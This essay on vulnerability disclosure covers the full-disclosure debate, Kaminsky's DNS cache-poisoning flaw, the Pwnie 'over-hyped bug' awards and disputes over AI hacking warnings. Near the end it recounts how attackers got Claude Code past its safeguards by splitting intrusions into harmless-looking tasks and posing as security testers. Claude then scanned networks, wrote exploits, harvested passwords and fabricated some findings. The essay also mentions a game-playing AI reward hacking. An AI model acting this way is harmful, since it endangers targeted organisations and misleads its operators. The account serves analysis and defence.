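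In 2002 Bill Gates declared security Microsoft's highest priority, and the company hired some of the hackers who had embarrassed it. Schneier gives L0pht much of the credit, saying in *LOpht in Transition* (Fitzgerald, 2007) that without tools like L0phtCrack Microsoft "would still be belittling, insulting and suing researchers". Marcus Ranum, who is credited with the first commercial firewall and had hired L0pht himself, says in the same article that the group changed the industry "for the worse", because its imitators used vulnerabilities almost as blackmail. Neither man can separate L0pht's influence from that of the worms, self-copying programs that spread through Microsoft's products in 2001 and gave the company its own strong reason to change.

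### Microsoft's case against "information anarchy"

Those worms were the main evidence in *It's Time to End Information Anarchy* (Culp, 2001). Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response centre, accepted that software would always have flaws and that its makers should do better, but he objected to people publishing step-by-step instructions for exploiting those flaws. Five worms, including Code Red and Nimda, had done billions of dollars of damage within a year. All five exploited flaws for which such instructions were available, and some contained the same code and even the same file names as the instructions.

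Culp also argued that publishing exploits didn't achieve what its supporters claimed. Administrators don't need to know how an attack works to install a fix, he wrote, any more than people need to know how to cause a headache before they take an aspirin. Published exploits hadn't frightened customers into protecting themselves either. Some fixes had been available for a year before the worms arrived, but few people had installed them. He wanted researchers to tell the maker first and, once a fix was ready, to publish which products the flaw affected, how much damage it could do and how users could protect themselves, but not how to exploit it. The Register's *MS ‘Security Framework’ is another .NET vulnerability* (2001) reported that large companies and security vendors liked the essay and nearly everyone else panned it.

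Culp had compared publishing exploits to shouting "fire" in a crowded cinema. Schneier replied the next month that there really was a fire. He imagined a graph of the danger from a flaw over time. It rises as more people learn of the flaw, jumps when someone writes an easy tool for exploiting it, and falls after the fix, though never to zero because many people don't install it. He called the area under this curve the "window of exposure". Secrecy is meant to reduce this area by keeping the curve low, and publication by making it short. Schneier thought publication worked better, partly because attackers sometimes know about a flaw for months before the software's maker does.

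Schneier and Culp agreed on several points. Both wanted researchers to warn the software's maker first. Schneier also thought it irresponsible to distribute attack tools that anyone could use, and he opposed publicity that mainly spread fear. Although he ran a security company himself, he was tired of companies that announced flaws to sell their own products, but he added that "a non-altruistic motive does not mean that the information is bad". The two disagreed about demonstration code, which Schneier considered necessary, and about what to do when a maker stalls. Culp's essay sets no deadline for a fix, so a maker who never finished one could keep the flaw secret forever.

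Culp has good evidence that worm writers copied published exploits, since the identical file names are hard to explain otherwise. It can't show how many worms there would have been without those exploits. His point about uninstalled fixes is a serious problem for full disclosure, because it suggests that publishing an exploit pressures the maker but has little effect on customers. But it also means the worst damage came after the fixes were out, when attackers could have found the flaws by studying the fixes.

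### Deadlines, numbers and bounties

The eventual compromise was coordinated disclosure with a time limit. By 2001 CERT was giving software makers 45 days, and Microsoft proposed 30 days of secrecy. In February 2002 Steve Christey and L0pht's Chris Wysopal circulated a draft industry-wide standard. *The Realities of Disclosure* (Morgenstern and Parker, 2002) reports that the draft had only a tepid reception, but time limits became normal anyway. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' software, has given makers 90 days since 2014. A deadline lets the maker prepare a fix in private while keeping the threat of publication that CERT's original system lacked.

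Since 1999 the non-profit MITRE has also run a public list, CVE, that gives each known vulnerability its own number. Customers can use the number to ask whether a maker has fixed that flaw. Having a number makes a flaw harder to forget, though it doesn't prove that an attack is practical.

Software makers also began to pay for reports of flaws. In a bug bounty programme, a maker rewards the first person to report a valid flaw, usually on condition that the finder keeps it private until there is a fix. A company that pays for a report can hardly call the flaw imaginary, although it decides which reports count. Early bounties were small. Miller (2008) listed Mozilla's at $500, while security companies bought flaws for $2,000 to $10,000 and one researcher valued a really good exploit at more than $100,000. *Merchants of vulnerabilities* (Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang, 2026) uses a mathematical model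 to show how higher bounties make it more likely that an honest hacker finds a serious flaw before a criminal does. It also points out that, because of the secrecy, users don't know they are exposed and so can't take precautions.

Gal-Or and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Ashish Arora and others which found that the threat of publication sped up fixes. Rahul Telang worked on both papers, so this isn't an independent endorsement. The Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) reanalysed Arora's data, which cover flaws from 2001 to 2003. After allowing for severity and other differences, it concludes that privately reported flaws took about 35% longer to fix than public ones. In the raw figures, the public flaws took longer. The post suggests that this is because researchers tended to report the most dangerous flaws privately and software makers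 fixed those first.

The printed results don't seem to support that conclusion. The model estimates how quickly fixes arrive, so a positive number means a faster fix. Severe flaws and open-source software both get positive numbers, as one would expect, but so does private reporting, on average. Unless the post describes its data the wrong way round, the 35% means that makers fixed privately reported flaws faster. The results do favour publication in 2003, the last year covered. The post calls its averaging "hand waving" and the model very poor, so its results neither confirm nor refute Arora's finding.

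A faster fix also helps only the people who install it. A study described in Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* found that in about nine of the 15 months it covered, attackers exploited flaws faster than defenders patched them.

### Dan Kaminsky's flaw in the domain name system

In early 2008 the security researcher Dan Kaminsky was looking for a way to stream videos faster when he found a flaw in the domain name system (DNS) that affected almost the whole internet. DNS turns names such as google.com into the numerical addresses that computers use. A server that doesn't know an address asks another server and stores the answer for a while. If an attacker's forged answer arrives before the real one, the server may store a false address and send its users to the wrong place. To prevent this, each answer has to repeat a random number from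 the question, but there are only 65,536 possible numbers.

Kaminsky's *DNS 2008 and the new (old) nature of critical infrastructure* recounts that the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein had warned in 1999 that attackers could guess the number. Other DNS experts replied that an attacker can only try when the server sends a query, and that a server that stores an answer for a day sends that query once a day. If the attacker can get 100 forged answers in before the real one, each attempt has a 100 in 65,536 chance of success, or about 1 in 655. At one attempt a day, the attack takes almost two years on average.

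Kaminsky found a way to avoid the wait. The attacker asks the server for names that don't exist, such as 1.google.com and then 2.google.com. The server can't have stored answers for these, so each request gives the attacker a new chance to get a forged answer in before the real one. A forged answer about the invented name can also carry a false address for the real name. An attacker can make hundreds of attempts in seconds, and Kaminsky's fastest test attacks took about ten seconds. The experts' reply to Bernstein had been reasonable, but it depended on the attacker having to wait.

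According to MIT Technology Review's *The Flaw at the Heart of the Internet* (2008), Kaminsky then telephoned Paul Vixie, whose organisation maintained the most widely used DNS software. Vixie understood the problem in 20 seconds, had his objections answered in another 20, and told Kaminsky never to repeat it over an unsecured phone. In March, engineers from 16 makers met in secret at Microsoft's headquarters. They agreed on a patch that made attackers guess a second random number, which raised the attempts needed from tens of thousands to billions. Attackers often find a flaw by comparing software before and after a fix, so the makers chose a fix that hid the exact problem and all released it on 8 July.

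Kaminsky announced the patch at a press conference that day. He asked other researchers not to speculate publicly for 30 days and promised to explain everything at the Black Hat security conference in August. Thomas Ptacek of the security company Matasano wrote that he doubted there was "any meat" to the announcement. He argued that the weakness was well known and that if the fix was just more randomness, "we already knew you were vulnerable". Another researcher, Dino Dai Zovi, said it looked like the work of "someone with a vested interest", since the secrecy was ideal publicity for Kaminsky's talk. An anonymous commenter called it "another overhyped bug".

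The doubters had reason to complain. System administrators had to decide whether to change a critical system without knowing why, and the patch caused trouble with some company firewalls. Kaminsky agreed that he was "breaking the rules" (McMillan, 2008, *Hackers gang up on Kaminsky over DNS*). But even people who didn't know the details had some evidence. The world's DNS makers weren't promoting a talk, as Kaminsky was, and David Dagon, a DNS researcher who had been briefed, pointed out that they would not all have released patches at once for no reason.

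Kaminsky then explained the flaw to Ptacek and Dai Zovi by phone. Within two days of the announcement, Ptacek had published a retraction, quoted in Financial Cryptography's *DNS rebinding attack/patch* (2008): "Dan Was Right. I Was Wrong." He told McMillan that Kaminsky had made a known kind of attack almost "point and click". The details had persuaded Ptacek that the flaw was real, but he withdrew only his charge about the evidence. On 19 July, in *Re: Speculation* (2008), he was still objecting to how Kaminsky had handled the flaw, criticizing the request that other researchers keep quiet and the wave of press before the conference.

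The secret lasted 13 days. On 21 July the German researcher Halvar Flake published a guess, based on a little basic reading, that was close but incomplete. He thought open speculation would help people prepare. Someone at Matasano then posted the full explanation on the company's blog. Dagon (2008), in *DNS issue accidentally leaked?*, concluded that this was a mistake and that Ptacek had drafted the post for release in August. Matasano took it down, but copies had already spread. Within days the Metasploit project, which makes attack tools for testing, released two exploits. Soon afterwards attackers took over some of AT&T's servers and showed users a fake Google page full of advertisements.

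By early August, Kaminsky said, 70% of the 500 largest American companies had patched their systems, and internet providers had protected more than 120 million broadband customers. Between 30 and 40% of name servers were still vulnerable. He had expected half of all servers to be patched after a year, but about 66% were patched after a month. These are his own figures, and they don't show how much of the patching was due to the publicity rather than the leak or the simultaneous release. Still, they suggest a faster response than before the 2001 worms, when customers had ignored fixes for up to a year. Dagon and colleagues later detected an attack on 1 to 3% of the unpatched servers they monitored, so the danger to those who waited was real. Other researchers nevertheless gave Kaminsky an award for the most overhyped bug.

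### The details that convince doubters also help attackers

Dai Zovi, by then convinced, described the problem Kaminsky had faced. Researchers have to explain a flaw to persuade others that it is serious, but publishing the details of a flaw like this one also gives attackers what they need, which could endanger the public. Without those details, people have good reason to suspect hype.

Kaminsky's telephone call was a partial solution. Ptacek knew enough to judge the flaw and had doubted it in public, so his retraction was far more persuasive than another statement from Kaminsky would have been. Everyone else could rely on his judgement without seeing the details. But the leak came from Ptacek's own company, and each person who learns a secret makes a leak more likely. If each person had an independent 2% chance of leaking it, the chance of a leak would be about a third with 20 people and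 nearly two-thirds with 50.

Secrecy can also fail without a leak, because outsiders can work out the flaw themselves. Kaminsky (2008), in *Black Ops 2008*, says the first outsider to do so needed about two days, and that the idea of hiding a flaw inside its patch is "officially discredited". Withholding the details may therefore protect people for only days or weeks, and makes sense only if they install the fix in that time.

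Kaminsky later regretted telling nobody in the security industry about the flaw except the software makers and the few experts who worked on the patch. In *This was not what I had in mind* (Kaminsky, 2008), he writes that he would never do it again, because researchers can't judge their own discoveries impartially and need others to check how serious they are. He also worried about imitators. After his talk, other researchers began announcing flaws without details, and the press reported them without waiting for more. Each announcement risked the credibility of the whole profession.

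### Where AI warnings differ

Much of this carries over when an AI model finds a flaw in a particular program. Coordinated disclosure works as before, and the maker can run the proof of concept whether a person or a model wrote it. The timing may change, though, as Gal-Or and colleagues argue that AI can shorten the time needed to write a fix while giving makers more reports to check. Makers who could fix flaws almost instantly would have little need for secrecy, but if they fall behind on checking reports, flaws stay secret longer and users remain exposed without knowing it.

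The parallel with Kaminsky is weaker when the warning is about a model's ability to find flaws. His secret had an end date because a patch was available and people were installing it. If a model finds 40 flaws in a web browser, the maker can fix all 40, but no patch to the browser removes the model's ability to look for more. The model's developer can restrict who uses it, which helps until somebody else builds one as good. Meanwhile, browser makers can use the model to find flaws before attackers do. Withholding a model can therefore give browser makers time for repairs, but it may never become safe to release.

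Claims about an unreleased AI model are also harder to test. Anyone with a Windows network could run L0phtCrack, but only the developer can test an unreleased model unless it gives others access. Microsoft sold the product that L0pht criticised, so it gained by calling the flaw theoretical. An AI developer that warns about its own model, by contrast, may gain by making the model sound powerful, which is why critics could call the warnings about Mythos marketing. The developer could still do what Kaminsky did and let a knowledgeable critic examine the evidence. The critic would have to be able to choose which programs to run the model on, since a few impressive successes don't show how often it fails.

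Outsiders can also watch what other companies do, as Dagon suggested in 2008. If software makers with no stake in the model's reputation hurry to fix the flaws it found, those flaws are probably real. Their response is weaker evidence of the model's ability, because people may have guided it or selected its best results.

A claim about a future system can't yet be tested by running it. L0pht's promise in April 1997 was a claim of this kind, and doubters had to wait only three months for the program. For nine years after Bernstein's warning, critics could accurately call an attack on a well-run server theoretical, since nobody had published a fast way to do it. But Bernstein had built the extra randomness into his own DNS software, which is why Ptacek, in the headline of his retraction, told people to patch every server except those running it. People who had acted on the theoretical warning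 were already safe. That precaution took little effort and would have been worth taking even if the attack had seemed unlikely. Delaying an AI system because of what its successors might do is a much greater sacrifice, so it is reasonable to ask for stronger evidence first.

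## Were the bugs that experts called over-hyped really minor?

Kaminsky's prize for the most overhyped bug was one of the Pwnie Awards, which a panel of security researchers has given since 2007 for the best and worst work in their field. The organisers' list, *Pwine Award Winners*, names a "Most Over-Hyped Bug" in eight of those years. Many people who call a warning hype couldn't carry out the attack themselves. These judges understood such attacks well, so their choices offer a small test of how accurate the label is when experts use it.

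| Winner | What people claimed | What the judges or other critics objected to | Known attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacBook Wi-Fi (2007) | An attacker nearby could take over an Apple laptop through its wireless software | A press frenzy with few public details | None widely reported |
| Domain name system, DNS (2008) | Attackers could send huge numbers of people to false addresses | Heavy press attention while the details were secret | Yes, within weeks |
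| MS08-067 (2009) | An attacker could take over a Windows machine across a network | Unclear, perhaps the panic over the Conficker worm | Yes, on millions of machines |
| Shellshock (2015) | Strangers could run commands on many web servers | Sensational press coverage | Yes |
| Badlock (2016) | Windows and the file-sharing program Samba had a crucial flaw | A countdown, logo and website for a bug that only caused crashes | None widely reported |
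| Cryptsetup (2017) | Holding down the Enter key opened an encrypted Linux computer | The disk stayed encrypted | None widely reported |
| Holey Beep (2018) | A program that makes computers beep could give a user administrator powers | Hardly anyone had the program | None widely reported |
| Super Micro (2019) | Chinese agents had hidden spy chips in American companies' servers | No proof | Nobody has publicly produced a chip |

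### Attackers used at least three of them

Microsoft's update MS08-067, released on 23 October 2008, fixed a flaw in Windows file and printer sharing (Aben, 2009, *Conficker/Conflicker/Downadup as seen from the UCSD Network Telescope*). Attackers were already using the flaw by then, and the Conficker worm soon used it too. *Know Your Enemy* (Leder and Werner, 2009) describes how the worm used the flaw to run its own code on a machine, downloaded a full copy of itself and then looked for more victims. The Pwnie Awards' own text on the worms lists victims from the British air force to Houston's municipal court, "along with millions of systems in between", and adds that Conficker was still spreading.

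The judges can't have meant that this flaw was harmless. They may have been thinking of the news coverage before 1 April 2009. Conficker was due to fetch new instructions that day, but little happened. eWEEK's *The Confounding Case of Conficker* called the episode a warning of "how quickly the hype can spin out of control". But *Conficker's Real Lesson* suggests that the coverage may have reduced the danger, because many people had ignored the update until then. Wolfgang Kandek of the security company Qualys blamed that delay for the millions of infections.

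The American government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, keeps a catalogue of flaws for which it has evidence of exploitation by attackers. CISA (2026) added the MS08-067 flaw to the catalogue on 20 May, almost 17 years after the prize.

Shellshock was a flaw in Bash, a program that runs typed commands on Linux, Mac and similar systems. Bash accepts settings from other programs, and it would run commands that an attacker added to the end of a setting. Some web servers passed visitors' text to Bash as settings, so a stranger could run commands on those servers. In *Why the bash vulnerability is such a big deal (updated)*, Rich (2014) thought Shellshock "might be worse than Heartbleed", a flaw found in April 2014 that exposed the memory of many web servers. Rich also warned that the first fix for Shellshock was incomplete.

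In Dark Reading's *‘Will it Blend?’ Earns Pwnie For Best Client Bug* (2015), the entry for the over-hyped prize describes Shellshock as "widespread, difficult to patch and not too hard to exploit", which could also describe a serious bug. Some security people, including Martijn Grooten, protested at the award, according to G5 Cybersecurity's *‘Epic Fail’*. CISA (2022) added two of the Shellshock flaws to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities in January of that year. It added a third on 2 October 2025, according to Field Effect's *Legacy vulnerabilities remain targets* (2025). Cyber Daily's *Another 5 vulnerabilities added to CISA’s KEV catalogue* traces that flaw to incomplete fixes for the earlier ones.

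The security trainer Troy Hunt wrote in *FREE Pluralsight Course* both that Shellshock "is a big thing" and that the hype was "somewhat overinflated". His own explanation of the bug drew more than 425,000 views in a week, and he objected to the press's sensational reporting of it.

The DNS flaw is the third that attackers are known to have used. The judges nominated it for most over-hyped bug before Kaminsky had given his talk, and Pwnie Awards' *The 2008 Pwnie Winner For Most Over-Hyped Bug* left it to "the masses" to decide "whether the hype and secrecy were worth it". One judge was Dino Dai Zovi, among the doubters Kaminsky had persuaded by phone. According to a post on the Full Disclosure mailing list, he had at first disqualified the flaw from the category for being "too awesome". It won anyway. InfoSec DramaReport's *Kaminsky Quittinq?* (2008), a mocking anonymous account of the ceremony,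 has the presenters saying that 60% of the category's nominations were for Kaminsky's bug.

### What "over-hyped" meant in the other cases

The MacBook dispute began in August 2006, when David Maynor and Jon Ellch showed a video of a break-in at the Black Hat security conference. *Security Firm Disclaims Mac Hack Demo* (2006) reports that SecureWorks, their employer or sponsor on the project, then clarified that they had attacked the laptop through another company's wireless software. Maynor had said that Apple's own software also had problems. Apple denied it, then fixed its wireless software two months later and credited an internal audit. In February 2007 Maynor showed his emails to Apple and crashed a machine remotely. *The 2007 Pwnie Winner For Most Over-Hyped Bug* (Pwnie Awards) concludes that Apple's patch "may or may not have been based on Maynor's findings".

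The Pwnie Award judges' complaint about missing evidence was a fair summary of an unresolved dispute. But Softpedia's *David Maynor Wins Pwnie Award For Most Overhyped Bug* (2007) said that the hack had "turned out to be nothing but lots of hot air". It treated the lack of evidence as proof that there was no flaw. A month later Maynor published the details, eWEEK reported.

Badlock's finders announced it weeks before the fix, with a countdown. In *The 2016 Pwnie Winner For Most Over-Hyped Bug*, the Pwnie Awards objected to this publicity "for a Denial of Service bug", meaning one that only lets an attacker crash a system or make it unavailable. The flaw was more serious than that. According to Microsoft's security bulletin, an attacker who could intercept traffic between two machines might impersonate a logged-in user. But because the attacker first has to get between the machines, Badlock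 is much less dangerous than MS08-067.

Most of the exaggeration about the Cryptsetup bug came from the press. Cryptsetup unlocks encrypted disks on Linux, and Marco and Ripoll (2016), in *CVE-2016-4484*, showed that repeatedly entering wrong passwords opened a command line with administrator powers. The Hacker News' *This Hack Gives Linux Root Shell Just By Pressing 'ENTER'* (2016) said that this gave an attacker "complete remote control" of the machine. But the command line belonged to a small temporary system that runs before the real one starts, and Black Hills Information Security's *Two Button PWNage* (2016) pointed out that the disks stayed encrypted, so most of the data remained out of reach. According to Foster's *Cryptsetup Initrd root Shell*, Ubuntu's security team gave the bug low priority because there were several other ways to get such a command line during startup. In the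 discussion under *The "cryptsetup initrd root shell" vulnerability* (2016), a commenter on Debian's side thanked the finders and agreed that the bug was real, objecting only to "the noise".

Holey Beep's website was a parody of bugs with logos. The judges liked the joke, and the Pwnie Awards' *The 2018 Pwnie Winner For Most Over-Hyped Bug* said the research had benefited "all 1.86% of systems that had beep installed".

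The Super Micro story is the only winner that the judges appear to have thought false. In 2018 Bloomberg reported that Chinese agents had added chips to circuit boards made by the company Super Micro, and said 17 people had confirmed the tampering. *Modchips of the State* reports that everyone allegedly involved denied it and that the US director of national intelligence had seen no evidence. Joe Grand, a hardware expert quoted in the story, said he had given the quotation over a year earlier and had seen no proof of this attack (ServeTheHome's *Bloomberg Sources Raise Questions* reprints his statement). The judges also gave the story their "Most Epic Fail" prize, under the title "Bloomberg's Infosec Fan Fiction". Bloomberg later stood by its reporting and added to it, as OSnews noted, but still produced no chip for outsiders to examine.

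So experts used "over-hyped" for a story they didn't believe, a minor bug with a logo, a real flaw whose finder was withholding the details, and a worm on millions of machines. Someone who hears only that experts called a bug over-hyped can't tell which of these they meant, and the difference matters a great deal when deciding whether to install the fix.

### Meltdown, Spectre and the missing attacks

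Meltdown and Spectre were flaws in how processors work ahead on instructions they may not need. A malicious program could use them to read memory that should have been off limits. The Pwnie Awards nominated them for most over-hyped bug in 2018. *The 2018 Pwnie Nominee For Most Over-Hyped Bug* called them "pretty awesome" but mocked news reports of the worst computer bug in history. It said such a bug should have led to "at least a few computers getting hacked", and nobody had yet seen an attack. On awards night, TechTarget (2018) reported, the two flaws won the prizes for best privilege escalation bug and most innovative research but lost the over-hyped prize to Holey Beep.

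The lack of attacks is good evidence against the claim "worst in history", but weaker evidence that the warnings were excessive, because processor makers, browser makers and cloud companies had rushed out fixes. According to the nomination, most devices would never get an update. If so, fixes can't fully explain the lack of attacks. They may still explain much of it, since attackers have most to gain on cloud machines, where strangers' programs share a processor, and cloud companies were among the first to patch. The flaws were also hard to exploit, and criminals had easier ways to break into systems.

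A member of the Full Disclosure mailing list defended Kaminsky's publicity for the DNS flaw because people at home couldn't fix it themselves and depended on their internet providers to patch it. In the position of those users, the member would be "screaming for publicity". If such publicity gets providers to patch a bug, the bug may look over-hyped afterwards, as the Year 2000 bug did.

### How much can eight prizes prove?

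Excluding Super Micro, which was a news story, the list has seven flaws. Attackers used at least three of them, and two of the seven are in CISA's catalogue, which holds less than 1% of all vulnerabilities with a CVE number. So attackers were far more likely to have used a flaw labelled over-hyped than an ordinary one.

This doesn't show that the label is a sign of danger. A bug had to be famous to win, and flaws in widely used software attract both reporters and attackers. A proper test would compare the winners with equally publicized bugs that didn't win, but seven cases are too few for that. The catalogue also dates only from 2021, so it may omit a flaw that criminals used for a year in 2008 and then abandoned.

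The prize is also partly a joke. Kerner (2015), in *OPM Wins Pwnie for Most Epic Fail at Black Hat Awards Show*, calls the awards "somewhat satirical". In 2008, when someone warned that the awards would lose credibility unless Kaminsky was nominated, the organiser Alexander Sotirov replied on the mailing list, "Credibility? We have credibility?!?" The official list also shows no winner in the over-hyped category for 2010, although Sotirov (2010), in *Pwnie Awards 2010*, invited nominations for it.

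The prizes can show that experts sometimes call flaws that do great damage over-hyped. A system administrator who skipped the MS08-067 update because of the award would have made a serious mistake.

### Should bugs have neutral names?

Many critics of hype object to the names given to bugs. Heartbleed, with its bleeding-heart logo, started the fashion in 2014, and researchers have since given names and websites to minor and serious flaws alike. In 2020 the CERT coordination centre launched Vulnonym, a project that used a Twitter account to give each new CVE number a neutral name made of an adjective and a noun. Leigh Metcalf, who announced it, argued that people need names because they remember them better than numbers, but that frightening names mislead because a bug with a name isn't necessarily severe.

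A neutral name avoids giving a false impression of a flaw's severity, but it doesn't indicate the true severity. If every flaw has a name, administrators still have to find out which ones matter, and with tens of thousands of new flaws a year, they won't remember most of the names. A coordination centre also can't stop researchers and reporters from using a catchier name. Publicising a name for a serious flaw can help, because a manager who has heard of Heartbleed on the news may approve a night of emergency work that they wouldn't have approved for a flaw identified only by a number.

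Branding can also make experts take a bug less seriously. Press coverage of Vulnonym reported that people had played down some serious bugs because they had a name and a logo. Dirty Cow, a flaw that let ordinary Linux users gain administrator powers, may be an example. *The 2017 Pwnie Nominee For Most Over-Hyped Bug*, from the Pwnie Awards, called it "one of hundreds of Linux kernel escalations so it probably doesn't need a logo", though it acknowledged that Dirty Cow's website was tongue in cheek. But Phil Oester had found the flaw by capturing an attack on a server he managed, so criminals were using it before it had a logo.

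### Bugs that experts thought were harmless

The Pwnie judges also mocked vendors for underrating bugs. In 2007 they shamed the makers of the operating system OpenBSD for treating a critical vulnerability as only a reliability problem. The 2008 award for best server-side bug went to a Windows flaw that Microsoft's specialists had called unlikely to be exploited "in real-world conditions", before Kostya Kortchinsky wrote a reliable exploit for it (Pwnie Awards' *The 2008 Pwnie Winner For Best Server-Side Bug*). At the 2009 ceremony where MS08-067 won the over-hyped prize, Linux won "Lamest Vendor Response" for "continually assuming that all kernel memory corruption bugs are only Denial-of-Service", according to Dark Reading's *Pwnie Awards Bring Fame and Shame*.

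In 2009, Arnold, Abbott and colleagues at MIT measured how often bugs in the kernel, the core of Linux, were recognised as security problems only after they had been fixed. For each of the 218 kernel vulnerabilities that received CVE numbers from 2006 to 2008, *Security impact ratings considered harmful* compared the date of the number with the date when developers had published the fix. A number assigned long after the fix suggested that the developers had thought they were fixing an ordinary bug.

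| Gap between the fix and its recognition as a security fix | Vulnerabilities | Share of the 218 |
|---|---|---|
| More than two weeks | 56 | 25.7% |
| More than four weeks | 38 | 17.4% |
| More than eight weeks | 31 | 14.2% |

During the gap, the fix was public, so attackers could study it, but many users didn't have it. Arnold and colleagues checked 30 of the slowest cases against Red Hat, a leading supplier of Linux. Red Hat's systems were affected by 24 of them, and it had fixed none of those before someone recognised the danger. On any day in 2007, between 6 and 16 such bugs were there for an attacker to find.

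On 19 November 2003, an attacker broke into the servers of Debian, a large volunteer project that distributes Linux, by exploiting a bug that the kernel's developers had fixed eight weeks earlier. Few people had installed the fix because nobody had classed the bug as a security problem. Debian discovered the break-in only because the intruder left odd messages in the logs.

Even careful analysis can underestimate a bug. In February 2001 the developers of sudo, a program that lets chosen users run commands as administrator, fixed a bug that could crash the program. The bug set a single byte of memory to zero and restored it almost at once. The security expert Florian Weimer studied it in detail and called an exploit "highly unlikely". By November a public exploit used the bug to take full control of the machine.

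Arnold and colleagues also looked for an exploitable bug themselves, as an attacker would. They read through old fixes for one version of the kernel and within a few hours found a fix, by then more than ten months old, that nobody had connected with security. In a few more hours they had a working exploit that made any user an administrator. Fedora 7, a version of Linux sponsored by Red Hat, never received the fix before its support ended.

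The 25.7% is the share of known vulnerabilities that experts were slow to recognise. The chance that a supposedly harmless bug is dangerous must be far lower, because each new kernel contains thousands of changes and most have nothing to do with security. Some of the gaps may also reflect late paperwork or developers who knew of the danger and said nothing, though a CVE number normally took less than a working day to get. But the count leaves out every vulnerability that nobody had recognised by the end of 2008, including the one that Arnold and colleagues found. The figures cover both minor and severe vulnerabilities, and in most of these cases there had been no warning for anyone to dismiss.

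They proposed installing all fixes promptly instead of sorting them by predicted danger, using technology that updates a running system without a restart. Arnold had an interest in the proposal because he had helped build one such tool, Ksplice. They wrote little about how often a hurried update breaks something.

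## What happened when warnings about AI hacking were called marketing?

The disputes over AI hacking had a precedent in the 2019 dispute over GPT-2, a model that could write fluent paragraphs on most subjects. That February, OpenAI held back the full version because people might use it to produce fake news and spam in bulk, and critics called this a publicity stunt. That summer, two recent graduates built a similar model. OpenAI released the full GPT-2 in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

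OpenAI had claimed that GPT-2 could write convincing text, which anyone with the model could test, and that OpenAI should therefore decide who could use it. The second claim was about policy, so a person could reject it while accepting the first. Both kinds of claim came up again in three disputes about Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded.

### David Sacks and "fear-mongering", October 2025

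The first dispute began with a speech by Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Clark (2025) compared humanity to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom. The child turns on the light and finds only a pile of clothes, but Clark said that people who look closely at AI find "a real and mysterious creature". He said he was "deeply afraid".

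As evidence, Clark cited an AI that was learning a boat-racing game at OpenAI, which he and Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, wrote about in 2016. Instead of finishing the race, it drove in circles to hit the same high-score barrel, setting its boat on fire each time. Clark also said that Anthropic's newest model showed more signs of being aware that it was a tool. But he made no claim about what a model could break into. He mentioned cyberweapons once, in a list of dangers that he thought experts should spend less time explaining, so that they could listen more to the public. He wanted people to force AI companies to publish data on the things that worried them.

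On 14 October Sacks replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also held the company "principally responsible" for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups, Pietsch (2025) reports in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. Regulatory capture usually means that a regulator serves the industry it should control, but Sacks meant that Anthropic was frightening lawmakers into passing rules that would burden its smaller competitors. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, summarized this as the claim that talk of AI safety is a commercial tactic, and called it a convenient argument for people who want AI to develop faster. Sacks was a venture capitalist, so he had his own reasons to side with startups.

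Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week later, Amodei (2025) answered more fully in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. Anthropic had supported SB 53, a California law that makes the largest AI developers publish their safety procedures. The law exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, and Amodei said Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. He also said that tens of thousands of startups were Anthropic's customers and that he would prefer a single federal standard to differing state laws. Anthropic had opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, as had almost all of the Senate, which voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

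The exemption for small companies is good evidence that Anthropic wasn't trying to crush startups, since a company with that aim would be unlikely to ask lawmakers to exempt them. Anthropic could still have had other commercial motives. It markets itself as careful, and a law that applies to large developers can cost its careless rivals more than it costs careful companies.

Nobody tested any claims in this dispute because none were testable. Clark had described a feeling and asked for transparency, Sacks attacked Anthropic's influence on state law, and Amodei defended the company's record there. The California law took effect in January 2026. Critics reused a phrase from the dispute within a month of the exchange.

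### The espionage report, November 2025

On 13 November Anthropic made a claim much closer to a concrete security warning. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described a hacking group that Anthropic called GTG-1002 and believed to be working for the Chinese state. In September the group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and had broken into "a handful" of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude had done 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

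The attackers built a framework, a program that ran several copies of Claude and tracked their progress. After an operator entered a target, the framework divided the attack into small jobs, such as scanning a network or checking a password, each of which looked harmless by itself. The operators told Claude that they worked for security companies and were testing a client's defences. Claude mapped the target's systems, looked for a flaw and wrote code to exploit it, then waited for a person to approve the break-in. Once inside, it collected passwords, tried them on other machines and sorted the stolen data by its value to a spy. A person had to approve the use of the passwords and decide which data to take.

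Claude also made things up. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as a secret discovery, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

The report named the model, the starting access and the result, but not the victims or the attackers' tools. Most of the evidence was in Anthropic's own logs, so outsiders couldn't test the claim.

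#### Critics who objected to the motive

Senator Chris Murphy responded to the report by calling for tougher regulation. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told him he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture". LeCun said Anthropic was "scaring everyone with dubious studies" so that regulation would wipe out open-source models, according to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*. Anyone can download and run an open model, which makes it hard to enforce rules about who uses it and for what. The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture* reported his accusation alongside the one Sacks had made a month earlier.

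LeCun had a point that such warnings can lead to restrictions on open models, though he also had an interest in opposing those restrictions because Meta had released open models. But Anthropic's report didn't recommend a ban on them. It recommended better safeguards, more sharing of information about attacks and more use of AI in defence, and it argued that companies should keep releasing capable models because defenders need them. Murphy was the one who called for regulation in response to the attack. LeCun's word "dubious" questions the evidence, but in the quoted remarks he didn't explain what was wrong with it.

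#### Critics who asked for the evidence

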